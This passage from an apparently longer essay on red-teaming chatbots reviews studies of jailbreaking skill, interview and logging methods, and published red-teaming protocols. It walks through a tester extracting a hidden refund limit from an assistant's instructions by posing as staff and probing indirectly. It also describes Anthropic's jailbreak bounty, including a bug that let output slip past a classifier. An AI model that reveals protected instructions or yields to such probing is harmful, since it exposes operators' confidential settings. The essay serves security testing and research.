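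### How much do red-teamers differ in skill?

The obvious way to test expert intuition is to give experts and novices the same target. *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu et al., 2024) did this with 92 people and GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. Participants rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The researchers classed the 46 people who chose 5 or less as novices and the other 46 as experts, and let half of each group use ChatGPT as an assistant. Everyone tried to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. They could make as many attempts as they liked and stop whenever they wanted.

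The self-rated experts tended to get detailed answers more often, and their answers tended to be more detailed, while some novices failed completely. Thirty-nine novices began by simply making the forbidden request, which never worked, while only 11 experts did. Most of the experts imitated jailbreaks that were already in circulation. The novices' attempts were more varied, perhaps because they knew fewer examples, and some of them invented an approach that the researchers had not seen before. This sort of expertise may help testers succeed quickly but narrow what they look for, which is a drawback when their job is to find new faults.

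The evidence for a gap between experts and novices is weaker than it looks. Yu and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of AI assistance, but they report no significance test for the difference between experts and novices. One of their two measures added up the scores of all of a participant's attempts, so it rewarded people who kept going. Few participants rated themselves 8 or above. The target was also too easy to separate good testers from brilliant ones. When the researchers had a simple program rework 766 of the participants' failed prompts, 729 eventually succeeded.

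Contests offer harder tasks and more participants. In September 2025 two security companies, HackerOne and Hack The Box, ran a ten-day contest with 11 challenges, most of which involved getting a chatbot to reveal protected information. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 504 people registered and 217 were active. About 98% of the active players solved the first challenge, but only 34% solved the last. The paper interprets this as a sharp division between an elite and everyone else.

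The 98% is nearly true by definition, because "active" meant having solved at least one challenge, and the first was the easiest. It excludes the other 287 registrants, some of whom may have tried hard and failed. The 34% understates success on the last challenge, because 47 of the 217 never opened it. Among those who did, 44% solved it.

Bozdemir and colleagues also divide the entrants by "experience", which they measure by the number of challenges solved, including the last one. Of the 124 entrants who solved at least ten challenges, 73 solved the last one, compared with one of the other 93. Because the last challenge counts towards experience, this comparison shows only that entrants who solved it tended to solve many challenges overall. Nobody recorded how long the entrants had been red-teaming, or whether they would do as well on new tasks.

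A solve can result from things other than personal skill. The report on the contest uses "players" and "teams" interchangeably, so one strong member may account for a whole team's record. The organisers accepted any route to the goal, and some teams solved the last challenge without using a feature the designers had expected them to need. That is fair in a contest, but two teams with the same score may have used quite different methods.

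Software can also supply the skill. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a systems engineer with no hacking experience used an AI tool to solve four of five tasks from a conventional security contest. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which compares human and automated attacks, warns that open contests attract everyone from the highly skilled to the largely inexperienced. We can therefore learn little about experts from the average entrant.

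Red-teamers very probably differ in skill, but no published score shows whose intuition is worth writing down. A better test would give each person many unfamiliar targets, the same number of messages and the same tools, then check whether the people who did best on one half of the targets also did best on the other.

### The critical decision method

Once an organisation has found somebody worth interviewing, it can use *cognitive task analysis*, a family of interview and observation methods for drawing out the decisions behind skilled work. Klein's version, the *critical decision method*, adapts an older technique for studying critical incidents at work. The standard account is Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor's *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge* (1989). Researchers have used the method with fire commanders, tank platoon leaders and paramedics. *A Knowledge Elicitation Techniques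 for Educational Development* describes a use closer to red teaming, with programmers who were expert at debugging complex systems.

The interviewer asks about one real event, because general questions such as "how do you decide what to try?" tend to get general answers. Experts handle routine cases without thinking and have little to say about them, and in completely novel cases they are novices too. Klein and MacGregor therefore look for cases in between, preferably from the previous three months, in which someone with less experience would probably have failed. The refund conversation qualifies because the colleague who worked from the tester's notes succeeded only once in twenty tries.

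The tester first tells the whole story with as few interruptions as possible. The interviewer then builds a timeline. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality advises in AHRQ's *Critical Incident Technique* that it should cover both what happened and what the person noticed and thought at the time. Fire commanders have to reconstruct events from memory, but a red-teamer has the transcript, so memory only has to supply the second part. For the refund case, the timeline might look like this:

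| Minute | What the transcript shows | What the tester recalls |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | The tester asks about the limit directly, and the assistant declines each time | Expecting to fail, but wanting to see how it refused |
| 6 | The tester starts asking about ordinary refunds | The refusals had become identical |
| 12 | The tester poses as a member of staff, and the assistant declines | It was a guess, not worth a second try |
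| 14 | The tester goes back to ordinary refunds | "Something earlier seemed odd" |
| 20 | The assistant states the limit of £80 | Relief |

Next, the interviewer marks the decision points, the moments when the tester could reasonably have done something else. Here they are at minutes 6, 12 and 14. The last is the most promising, because the tester made the right move and could not say why.

The interviewer now goes through each decision point with a set of probes. The main ones ask:

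- what the tester saw or noticed, down to the exact words
- what they were trying to achieve, and whether that had just changed
- what they expected to happen next
- what else they could have done, and why they did not do it
- whether the situation reminded them of an earlier case
- what a less experienced person would have done
- what information they would have liked to have.

When asked to point to what seemed odd, the tester scrolls back to two answers from minute 9. The assistant had offered to handle a small refund itself but had mentioned passing the customer to a colleague for a larger one. The tester had noticed the difference without thinking about it and had gone back to explore it after the staff ruse failed. The original notes contained only "ask about refunds", so a newcomer following them would have seen two polite answers and moved on.

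The interviewer then asks a second expert tester, who has not heard the story, to read the transcript up to minute 14 and say what stands out and what they would do next. If the second tester picks out the same two answers, the cue is probably more than one person's quirk. If they pick out something else, the interviewer records what each tester noticed. Klein's colleagues similarly interviewed nurses who could tell that a premature baby was developing an infection before blood tests showed it. They then confirmed the cues with nurses at another hospital before building a training programme on them.

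A single success is weak evidence, and Klein and MacGregor also look for errors. In the refund case, the interviewer can search the transcripts of the colleague's nineteen failures for the moment when the assistant treated two amounts differently. If it often appeared and the colleague missed it, the notes need to describe the cue. If it rarely appeared, the tester must have done something earlier to cause it, and the interviewer should go back to minute 6.

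The method is meant to explain decisions based on recognition, but Klein and MacGregor admit that cues for these decisions were "particularly difficult" to obtain. Time pressure made the problem worse, so red-teamers, who can usually pause, may be easier to interview than fire commanders. The interviewer also needs some skill, though Militello (2026) reviews a set of simplified methods published in 1998 for practitioners with no background in cognitive psychology.

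### Do experts leave out 70% of their decisions?

People who recommend these interviews often say that experts leave out about 70% of what they know when they explain a task. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*, for example, states that medical experts typically fail to describe about 70% of the critical decisions. The figure comes from studies of surgeons and is much less general than these claims suggest.

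Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy. They told the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible, and afterwards asked them to add anything they had missed. They then interviewed the same surgeons using cognitive task analysis and compared the teaching with the steps and decisions identified in the interviews. While teaching, the surgeons had described 43%, 25% and 38% of the decision points, and between 46% and 61% of the steps.

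The list of decisions was short. Sullivan and colleagues give its length as 14 in some places and 16 in others. The percentages fit 16 better, which would mean the surgeons described seven, four and six decisions. One analyst produced the list from the three surgeons' interviews, with no outside standard to check it against. Some decisions may also have had no reason to come up. For instance, a surgeon who finds no polyp has no reason to explain how to choose an instrument for removing one.

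Sullivan and a later group of colleagues repeated the exercise with an emergency operation to open the airway, this time interviewing three additional surgeons before drawing up the list. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reported that the three surgeons who taught the procedure left out 73% of the decisions, of which the list had only five, and 51% of the actions. Another much-cited paper, *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012), reported that surgeons recalling a procedure unaided omitted almost 70% of the information a novice would need, a broader category than decisions.

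In all the studies, surgeons left out a lot, and the two by Sullivan's groups suggest that they omit decisions more than actions. The studies don't establish that the 70% figure holds for all experts, and they give no figure for red-teamers, who work in writing and can reread every word. In the 2014 study, prompting surgeons in an interview raised the share of steps they described from 44% to 66%. That is an increase of 22 percentage points, or 50% more steps, though later writers have reported it as "22% more steps". A third of the steps were still missing after the interview, which is a good reason to question more than one expert.

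The more important test is whether people learn better from the results. The neonatal article cites a meta-analysis of training based on cognitive task analysis, which found an average benefit of 0.87 standard deviations, a large effect for any kind of teaching. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee would outperform about 80% of those who had conventional training. But a course built on such interviews usually contains more detail than the course it replaces, and may be better organised, so the interviews may not account for the whole gain. The average also comes from other occupations, and only trials with red-teamers could show whether they would gain as much.

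Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate that a trained analyst needs 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of expertise. At that rate, the twenty-minute refund conversation would take ten to twelve hours. That much time is hard to justify for a prompt that will stop working next month, but reasonable for a cue that testers will meet again in other assistants.

### Explanations made up afterwards

A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt the interviews. Perhaps the tester went back to ordinary refunds on a whim, and found the two odd answers only because an interviewer kept asking for a reason. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no access to what influenced their judgement and offer a plausible cause instead. The subjects in the electric-shock experiment that Polanyi cited also couldn't say what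 they were responding to.

Kahneman and Klein accept that researchers cannot expect people to explain their decisions accurately, and they treat the interviews as material from which to infer what happened. The order of the questions therefore matters. If interviewers ask a tester what was on the screen before asking for reasons, they can check the answers against the transcript. Having some testers think aloud as they work, as Inie and colleagues did, also helps because it leaves them less time to compose a story. Klein could not do this with fire commanders because he could not schedule an emergency, but testers can work on a difficult chatbot at any time.

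The nurses' case suggests that experts do more than make up respectable reasons. People inventing an explanation would probably give the textbook one, but some of the cues the nurses described were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital agreed with them, which shows only that they believed the same thing. To prove that the cues work, someone would have to record them in advance and see which babies fell ill.

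With a chatbot, it is easy to check whether the tester really used the cue. The interviewer could prepare several versions of the conversation up to minute 14, removing the cue from some by having the assistant treat both amounts alike, and ask the tester for the next move in each. If the tester goes back to refunds just as often without the cue, the explanation was probably invented. Since the tester will remember the original conversation, the versions should use a different shop and different amounts.

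The other question is whether the cue helps anyone who uses it. To test this, the interviewer would start many conversations from the same point on a fixed copy of the assistant, follow up the difference in half of them and do something else in the rest. The answers to the two questions can differ, because a tester may describe their own thinking inaccurately and still give good advice. For a newcomer who has to find the refund limit tomorrow, what matters is whether the cue helps.

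## Learning from one's own sessions through reflective practice

Interviewing experts about their decisions takes many hours. Testers could recover some of the same knowledge themselves in much less time by keeping a record as they work and reviewing it afterwards. Much of the thinking about how professionals learn this way goes back to Donald Schön, a philosopher at MIT, and his book *The Reflective Practitioner*.

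### Schön's case against technical rationality

In *From Technical Rationality to Reflection-in-Action*, Schön (1983) criticises what he calls *technical rationality*, the view that professionals solve problems by applying scientific theory and technique to ends that everyone already agrees on. Professional schools arranged their courses around this view. Medical students, for example, spent two years on basic science before learning clinical skills.

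Schön objects that somebody has to decide what the problem is, which he calls *problem setting*, before anyone can solve it. Engineers can use their techniques to build a road but not to choose which road to build, and those techniques won't help much if the road turns out to destroy a neighbourhood. Standard methods also fail when a case is unlike those in the textbook. A doctor who recognises measles knows what to do next, but Schön quotes an ophthalmologist who said that 80 or 85% of cases fitted no familiar category.

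Professionals who rely on their techniques even when a case doesn't fit them may distort the facts of the case. They stop noticing awkward facts, or explain them away with what Schön calls "junk categories", as when analysts blame "politics" because a client ignored their advice. A red-teamer who dismisses every odd reply as a hallucination is doing much the same.

### Reflection during the work and after it

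Skilled people usually act without thinking about how they do it. Schön calls this *knowing-in-action*, and he cites Polanyi's work on tacit knowledge in support. People tend to start reflecting when something surprises them. In *reflection-in-action*, a practitioner questions the understanding that led to the surprise, forms a different account of the situation and acts on it. That action is an experiment, because its result counts for or against the new account.

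The same ophthalmologist had a patient with both an inflamed eye and glaucoma, and the treatment for each condition made the other worse. The ophthalmologist stopped both treatments instead of trying to balance them, and waited. The glaucoma disappeared, which showed that the treatment had been causing it, and the inflammation continued in a much milder form. After seeing these results, the ophthalmologist changed the goal to reducing the symptoms just enough for the patient to go back to work, and gave only very small doses.

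*Reflection-on-action* is the same kind of questioning once the work is over. *Bringing Design to Software* describes a designer who pauses to think back over a project and may form a new theory of it. One of Schön's examples shows how much this can depend on a good record. Teachers in an MIT project watched a videotape of two boys separated by a screen, one telling the other how to copy a pattern of coloured blocks. The second boy soon went wrong, and the teachers decided that he couldn't follow directions. Then a researcher pointed out that the first boy had asked for a green square, although all the squares were orange. When the teachers watched the tape again, they saw that the second boy had been making sensible attempts to follow an impossible instruction. Without the tape, they would probably have kept believing that he couldn't follow directions.

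### Where red teaming fits, and where luck interferes

Inie and colleagues saw reflection-in-action in how their participants planned attacks as they went, because either the goal or the model was new each time. Most of the amateurs spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. One participant described reading the output, looking for problems and working backwards to a clearer instruction.

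Inie and colleagues also quote Schön's description of such experiments as "at once exploratory, move testing and hypothesis testing". The refund conversation contains all three. Asking about the limit just to see how the assistant refuses is exploratory. Posing as a member of staff is move testing, since the tester wants to know whether it gets the assistant to state the limit. Asking about a small refund and a large one can test the hypothesis that the limit affects the assistant's answers even when the assistant won't state it.

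Schön's practitioners often have to learn from single cases, but red-teamers can usually repeat an attempt. Inie and colleagues liken attacks to "wicked problems", a term from planning for problems that have no complete list of solutions and where each solution can be tried only once. That last restriction rarely applies to chatbots. The ophthalmologist could not start again with the same untreated eye, but a tester with a fixed copy of the target can send the same message a hundred times. A red-teamer who relies on a single attempt anyway will often credit insight for a result that was due to luck.

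Suppose every message has a one-in-five chance of getting the refund limit, however the tester words it. If the tester tries five wordings, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. So about two times in three, the tester ends up with a wording that worked, and probably with an explanation of why it worked, even though the wording made no difference.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often models change their decision to refuse or comply when given the same prompt again. The average flip rate was 19.4% at a common setting for randomness, and 7.8% even at the setting meant to remove it. A single run misclassified 7.6% of prompts, while ten or more runs gave 98% reliability. These are averages over a set of prompts, many of which a model presumably refuses every time. Red-teamers spend much of their time on borderline requests, for which a single run is probably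 less reliable.

People readily draw conclusions from single runs. For *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) asked people without AI expertise to improve a cooking chatbot's instructions so that it would guide an amateur through a recipe as a professional chef might. According to a summary on the blog Chuniversiteit, the participants struggled largely because they generalised too much from one success or failure and treated the chatbot as if it were a person. An attacker gets the same kind of feedback, although these participants were not attacking the chatbot.

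### A session log

A log can make both the reflection and the luck visible. If the refund tester had kept one, the entry for minute 9 might have looked like this:

| Part of the entry | When | What the tester writes |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | Before the move | It will give the same general policy for any amount. 10% chance that the answers differ. |
| Move, by family | Before the move | Rhetoric: indirect questions about two invented refunds, a cheap item and an expensive one |
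| Result | After | It offers to handle the small refund itself and would pass the large one to a colleague. |
| Surprise | After | The answers differ, though it refused every direct question about a limit. |
| Revised explanation | After | It is applying the limit while refusing to state it. Or this was chance, or it was reacting to the items and not the amounts. |
| Next test | After | Ten fresh conversations, with the two amounts swapped between the items. If the amount matters, the larger refund should go to a colleague in at least eight. |

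The tester records only the family of the move because the transcript already contains the exact words. The tester also writes down rival explanations so the next test can distinguish between them. If the assistant was reacting to the items, swapping the amounts should not change which item it passes on.

Suppose the assistant sends the larger refund to a colleague in six of the ten conversations and treats both refunds alike in the other four. The results are consistent with the tester's explanation, but the forecast of eight was too high. Another tester who tries the move once now knows that it may well make no visible difference, which the original notes didn't mention.

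When the assistant finally states £80, the tester still has to check that it didn't make the figure up. Some participants in Inie and colleagues' study dealt with this problem by writing the hidden instructions themselves, so they knew the secret in advance. The refund tester could likewise put a limit of £65 into a private copy of the assistant and see whether the answer changes to £65.

The tester has to write down the expectation before the move because of hindsight bias, people's tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once they know it happened. After seeing the two answers, the tester might sincerely remember having suspected a difference all along, which would leave no surprise to explain. The written 10% makes that memory hard to believe. The expectation also has to be specific enough to be wrong, because "it may react differently" would fit almost any reply.

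A tester can also score each forecast by squaring the difference between it and the outcome (1 if the predicted event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 10% for something that happened scores 0.81. If a tester's moves succeed one time in five, writing "20%" every time would average 0.16, so the tester has to average below 0.16 to show any ability to tell good moves from bad ones. The tester also has to log the moves that went as expected, since a log of surprises alone would leave out most of the evidence.

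### Evidence from debriefs

Armed forces have long held structured discussions after exercises, known as *after-action reviews* or debriefs. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary of the research for US child-welfare agencies, lists the usual questions: what people expected to happen, what happened, what went well and why, and what they could improve. A team that didn't write down its expectations beforehand has to answer the first question from memory.

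*Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples from 31 studies, with a total sample size of 2,136. Debriefs improved performance by an average of 0.67 standard deviations, or 0.54 without the three largest results. The effects were similar for teams and individuals, but smaller when researchers measured performance objectively (0.58) than when somebody rated it (1.07). The average debrief took about 18 minutes.

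The paper describes its main result as a 25% improvement, and Muñoz (2022) repeats that figure. The 25% appears to be a gain in percentile rank, so it doesn't mean that a red team would find 25% more faults. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.67 standard deviations would move an average performer from the 50th percentile to the 75th, and the paper's other percentages fit the same calculation. Muñoz also cites a later meta-analysis by Keiser and Arthur (2020), which found a larger effect of 0.79 standard deviations.

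Most of this evidence comes from training. Forty of the 46 samples used simulated tasks, and 28 were medical. The six from real work gave a somewhat smaller effect, 0.56. Many studies did not assign people to groups at random, so the groups that held debriefs may have differed in other ways. All the studies predate today's chatbots. Red teaming a fixed copy of a chatbot resembles a simulation exercise in some respects, but red-teamers often have no procedure to learn that instructors already know to be right, as trainees do when they practice resuscitating a simulated baby.

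The results do not show that a private log works, because Tannenbaum and Cerasoli excluded diaries and solitary reflection. Their definition of a debrief required a team or at least one outside source of information. They accepted video as an outside source, so checking the log against the full transcript might narrowly meet the definition.

Involving a second person would be safer. Debriefs with a facilitator had an effect size of 0.75, against 0.25 for those without, although the lower figure comes from only two samples. QIC-WD reports that individuals learn more when a subject expert leads the review, whereas teams do better leading their own. The evidence on format is less consistent. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found almost no difference between debriefs that used video or similar aids and those that didn't, while QIC-WD reports that objective records generally help. Neither found good evidence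 that a highly structured debrief works better than a looser one.

Twenty minutes with a colleague would probably be enough for the refund case. The colleague reads each expectation and result in the log, looks at the matching part of the transcript, and suggests an explanation before hearing the tester's. If they disagree, they choose a test that would distinguish between the two explanations. AHRQ's *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, written for healthcare teams, recommends ending a review with lessons and goals, and avoiding blame. Blame would be especially harmful here, because testers who expect a manager to judge their forecasts have a reason to make only safe ones.

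### Objections

Schön defines his terms loosely. He says reflection-in-action takes place while action can still make a difference, which may be seconds for a lawyer in court and months in an antitrust case. A red-teamer who returns to the same fixed copy the next morning could be reflecting in action or on it. If almost any thinking counts as reflection, it is also hard to imagine a result that would show reflection doesn't work. Researchers could study the use of a log without settling these terms, because they could compare testers who wrote a forecast before sending the message with testers who didn't.

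In a blog post on the book, the computer scientist Alan Dix (2010) makes a different criticism, that Schön contrasts science and practice too sharply, partly because of when he was writing. This is fair, although Schön did hope to connect the art of practice with "the scientist's art of research". A log entry with rival explanations and ten repeat runs is already close to an ordinary experiment.

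A more serious worry is that reflection can strengthen a mistaken theory. Schön retells an experiment in which children balanced blocks on a metal bar. Some blocks had extra weight at one end, but children of six or seven placed every block at its middle. When the weighted blocks fell, some children placed them at the middle again, more and more carefully, and finally declared them impossible to balance. Children of seven or eight tended to work out that the middle was the wrong place for these blocks, and eventually felt the weight of each block before placing it. A red-teamer who keeps trying more elaborate role play and then declares the model secure makes the same mistake as the younger children.

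The children had reliable feedback because a weighted block falls every time, but a wrong theory about a chatbot will sometimes succeed by luck. Written forecasts help because the misses accumulate, though a determined tester can explain away each one. A colleague may not catch the error either, because they may share the same theory. The best protection is a repeat test that could prove them both wrong, provided the tester is willing to run it.

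Logging also interrupts exploratory work. One participant in Inie and colleagues' study described a trance of trial and error and compared red-teaming to hacking at something with a machete. Somebody in that state will not want to fill in a form before every message. Schön's account gives this objection some support, because he thinks jazz musicians reflect through a feel for the music and probably not in words.

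Nobody appears to have measured how much of a red-teamer's time logging takes, but three one-minute entries would take up 15% of a twenty-minute session. A tester can limit that time by separating exploration from testing. During exploration, the software saves the transcript and the tester only marks surprising replies. When they come back to test one of those replies, they write down what they expect, and they count only the retest as evidence.

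A team could test whether keeping a log is worthwhile by tossing a coin before each session to decide whether the tester keeps one. It would then compare how many new faults testers found with and without a log, and how many of those faults a colleague could reproduce from the notes. Logging might well reduce the number of new faults found but increase the number a colleague could reproduce.

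## What published red-teaming protocols specify and what they leave to judgement

An organisation that wants several people to test a system in a comparable way has to decide some things before testing starts, such as who will attack, what they will try to achieve and who will judge whether they succeeded. Several bodies have published protocols for this, which tend to be specific about preparation, judging and records, but much vaguer about how to find a fault.

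### Checklists, phases and steps

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit foundation that publishes free security guidance, released its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* in January 2025. OWASP (2025) calls it a primer that offers "a concise list of techniques rather than fully fleshed-out methodologies". The guide divides the work by what is tested: the model alone, the safeguards around it, the wider software, and how people and other programs use the system once it is running.

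Each part has a checklist, and the one for the model alone has 68 entries. One entry, which reads only "Testing system prompt recovery", covers the refund limit because the shop had put the limit in the model's hidden instructions. Another, "Evaluating unknown vulnerabilities", is broad enough to describe all of red-teaming.

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), released in October 2026, divides the work into eight consecutive phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company, explained the phases in July, when OWASP had released a draft for comment. During reconnaissance, for example, testers might work out which family of models a system uses from the way it refuses unsafe requests. During mapping, they chart every point where somebody could reach or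 influence the system, then compare these points with lists of known threats to produce a test plan. At the end, the team turns each successful attack into an automatic test that runs again when developers change the system. NeuralTrust is not a neutral source, since it contributed to the manual and the appendix features one of its own attack techniques.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) divides the work into 15 steps, grouped into planning, attacking and reporting. The institute published the first version in September 2024, drawing on existing literature and industry practice. It then had a team red-team a real system, a language model that looks up documents before it answers, and revised the guide in March 2025. An annex, the institute's *Detailed Explanation Document* (2025), explains that it did this because the attacking stage demands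 a lot of expertise and readers needed more practical help with it. Few protocol writers report testing and then revising their protocols. The trial shows that one team could work through the steps, but not whether a second team would find the same faults.

The planning steps are the easiest to follow, and a competent project manager who had never attacked a chatbot could do most of them. Somebody writes a proposal with a purpose, a schedule and a cost. The team collects diagrams of the system, warns the people who monitor it so that they don't mistake the test for a real attack, and agrees on whom to call if something breaks.

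### Anthropic's jailbreak bounty, step by step

OWASP and the Japanese institute wrote for any AI system, so each team has to supply its own goals, whereas Anthropic designed its protocol for a single system and set the goals itself. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic paid outsiders to attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now several generations old. Two *classifiers*, models trained to spot forbidden content, guarded it. One checked what the user typed, and the other checked the reply as it was generated and could stop it partway.

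Anthropic began with a threat model. It was worried about people without scientific training who wanted help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a person would need detailed answers to many questions and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one. The company therefore cared less about a trick that worked once than about a *universal jailbreak*, a single approach that reliably gets detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a field.

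Anthropic recruited participants through HackerOne, which runs *bug bounties*, programmes that pay outsiders to report faults. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, based on their availability, red-teaming experience and ethical judgement. They included university professors, academic researchers, contractors who had long red-teamed language models, and "motivated newcomers". Anthropic estimates that 183 were active, meaning that they sent at least 15 messages and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

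Every participant got the same ten questions and a description of how the safeguards worked, and had to find one approach that would get all ten answered. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many questions the reported approach got answered.

To decide what counted as an answer, the company first put the questions to versions of the model that had no safety training. It then generated a rubric for each question, listing the key information these unprotected answers had in common. A language model marked each submitted answer against the rubric, and the answer passed if it scored at least half the unprotected answers' average. For example, if the unprotected answers contained eight of the listed points on average, a submitted answer needed four.

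For most of the programme, participants could resubmit a report once, after Anthropic told them which answers had passed. Sharma and colleagues point out that real attackers would get less help, because most could not judge the quality of an answer themselves.

The company also estimated how many hours participants had worked. It divided the usage logs into fixed blocks of time and counted the blocks in which each person had been active. It then surveyed active participants about their hours, paying $50 per response regardless of the hours they reported, and used the replies to calibrate the count. It estimated a total of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. If the inactive participants contributed little, that is about 26 hours per active participant. Sharma and colleagues warn that the estimate may be too high because people may have overstated their hours.

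Participants submitted 113 reports. None passed on all ten questions, and nine passed on more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as an answer from an unprotected model, no report passed on more than five questions, and no participant passed on more than six across all their reports. Anthropic paid out $95,000.

That is an impressive result for the classifiers, but it depends on decisions about what to count. One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic investigated and found a programming error that let up to 128 *tokens* (fragments of text) reach the user after the classifier had flagged the reply. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to how the company had deployed the classifiers, not to the classifiers themselves. The distinction is reasonable if the aim was to test a design. But somebody trying to build a weapon would not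 care which component had failed, and under a protocol that defined the target as the whole deployed system, the error would have counted as a serious fault.

The rubric caused errors in the other direction. In most of the best-scoring reports, participants had found ways to earn marks without getting much dangerous help. Some reworded a question until it sounded harmless, and others obtained very long answers that earned points by their length. When Anthropic gave a sample of the participants' messages to a model with no safety training, only about 16% of them passed. Sharma and colleagues think this was because the participants had changed the meaning of the questions. Anthropic had told the participants what it would pay for and they had worked out how to produce it, so they weren't cheating.

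The tested system was also too strict for ordinary use, as it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's public chatbot. Anthropic later built classifiers that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but the paper evaluates those with automated attacks, so the thousands of hours of bounty testing aren't evidence that the later classifiers resist attack.

### The same questions for each protocol

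| | OWASP | Japan AI Safety Institute | Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The team builds one for each system | The team writes risk scenarios, then attack scenarios | Someone without expertise who wants detailed help with weapons |
| Choice of testers | A mixed team, with skills from security testing to social science | An expert attacker independent of the system's manager, plus experts in its subject | 405 people chosen from 800 applicants |
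| Instructions | Checklists for four parts of the system | 15 steps, with examples | Find one approach that answers ten set questions |
| Time or query budget | The team decides | The team decides, and ranks scenarios to fit | Participants decided; about 4,720 hours in all |
| Stopping rule | The team decides | "Stop/go" criteria, agreed in advance, in case the test causes trouble | One resubmission per report |
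| Judge | Automated checks, with people reviewing the results | Criteria set in advance; experts check the successes that tools report | A language model with a rubric for each question |
| Repeats | Several attempts per prompt, with 15 as an example | The team sets a number to suit its criteria | One approach tried on ten questions |
| Records | Test case and evidence for each finding | Logs, attack inputs and screenshots | Reports, usage logs and surveyed hours |
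| What is reported | Severity, impact and recommended fixes | Results, plus high-risk scenarios the team decided not to run | Success by report, person and question; estimated effort |

The two general guides often tell the team to settle a question itself. This is hard to avoid in a document meant for both banks and hospitals, but it means that two teams can follow the same guide and run exercises with little in common. The Japanese institute's stop/go criteria, for instance, concern damage to the system, so a team that has found nothing after a week still has to decide whether it has looked hard enough. In practice, it will probably stop when its budget runs out.

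Teams that follow the same numerical rule can still reach different verdicts. OWASP suggests trying each prompt repeatedly, and gives the example of flagging a prompt as a possible vulnerability if it succeeds after 15 attempts. If an attack works one time in twenty, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. Two teams that each try the attack 15 times will reach opposite verdicts about half the time. With 60 attempts, each team would have about a 95% chance of detecting it.

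The institute advises keeping records because the team will need to repeat the attack once developers have fixed the fault. It tells testers working by hand to send their messages through a program that saves every one, and to take a screenshot when an attack succeeds. The refund tester's page of notes would not have met this standard, although a saved transcript would have come close.

Microsoft's and OpenAI's accounts of their own exercises are less useful as protocols because, as Feffer and colleagues found, they leave out important details. OWASP's guide describes the practice of several influential organisations without naming them, so readers can't easily check the descriptions. "Organization A" has had a formal AI red-teaming process since 2018 and now relies on an automated framework. This fits Microsoft, which built such a framework because it had too many products to test entirely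 by hand.

### Where a stranger would get stuck

A capable new employee at the shop who has never attacked a chatbot could use the Japanese guide to do useful preparation that requires no talent for attack. They would draw the diagram the guide calls for, showing the assistant and its connections, and mark the refund limit as information to protect. They would then write a risk scenario in which dishonest customers learn the limit, trim their claims to fit it and cost the shop money. Finally, they would decide to attack a copy of the assistant from outside, as a customer would.

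The next step is to develop attack scenarios. The institute suggests considering three barriers: whether a malicious message can get past the input checks, whether it can make the model produce something forbidden, and whether the result can get past the output checks. The employee writes that a customer will persuade the assistant to state the limit and that no filter will stop the reply. This fits the template but only restates the goal.

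Examples help here, but the main guide has few. Three of its tables set out attack scenarios for seven kinds of safety concern, but each table has one row filled in and six left blank. The institute also supplies a fuller set of sample documents, in Japanese, for a chatbot that answers staff questions about company data. An employee testing a similar chatbot could copy much of that set, but would have to invent more for a less similar target.

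When the attack begins, the guide recommends first trying many known kinds of attack, often with an automated tool, to see which ones seem to work. Experts then check the apparent successes, because the tools report many false ones, and adapt the promising attacks to the target. Finally, the team tries the adapted attacks on the whole system and adjusts them according to the replies. The institute describes the prepared attacks as "only a starting point" and says the adjustments call for extensive experience and knowledge of many past incidents. The refund tester was at this stage when two polite answers, about a small refund and a large one, turned out to differ. The advice to adjust attacks according to the replies is correct, but it doesn't help a tester notice such a difference.

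Other documents leave the same gap. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* lists "Develop Attack Scenarios" as a step and describes it as the "design of attack scenarios and edge cases". The Exchange is a separate OWASP project, and its editors say on its home page, *AI Exchange*, that it shaped ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard for AI security. OWASP's guide quotes NIST as saying that the quality of the results is "related to the background and expertise of the AI Red Team itself".

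Anthropic's protocol has the same gap, but Anthropic dealt with it by paying people for their attacking skill instead of describing that skill. With the same questions, rubrics and model, an outsider could run most of the bounty: recruit people, collect their reports, have a model grade them and count the passes. Writing the ten questions would be harder. Only four reports succeeded on the most resistant question, while more than 30 succeeded on the easiest, so a different ten could have given quite different results. Sharma and colleagues advise choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered, which requires knowing how weapons are made. The instructions for the attack itself hardly go beyond stating the goal. This was a sensible way to test a safeguard, but a newcomer would learn little from the protocol about how to attack one.

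### Agreeing on violations before testing

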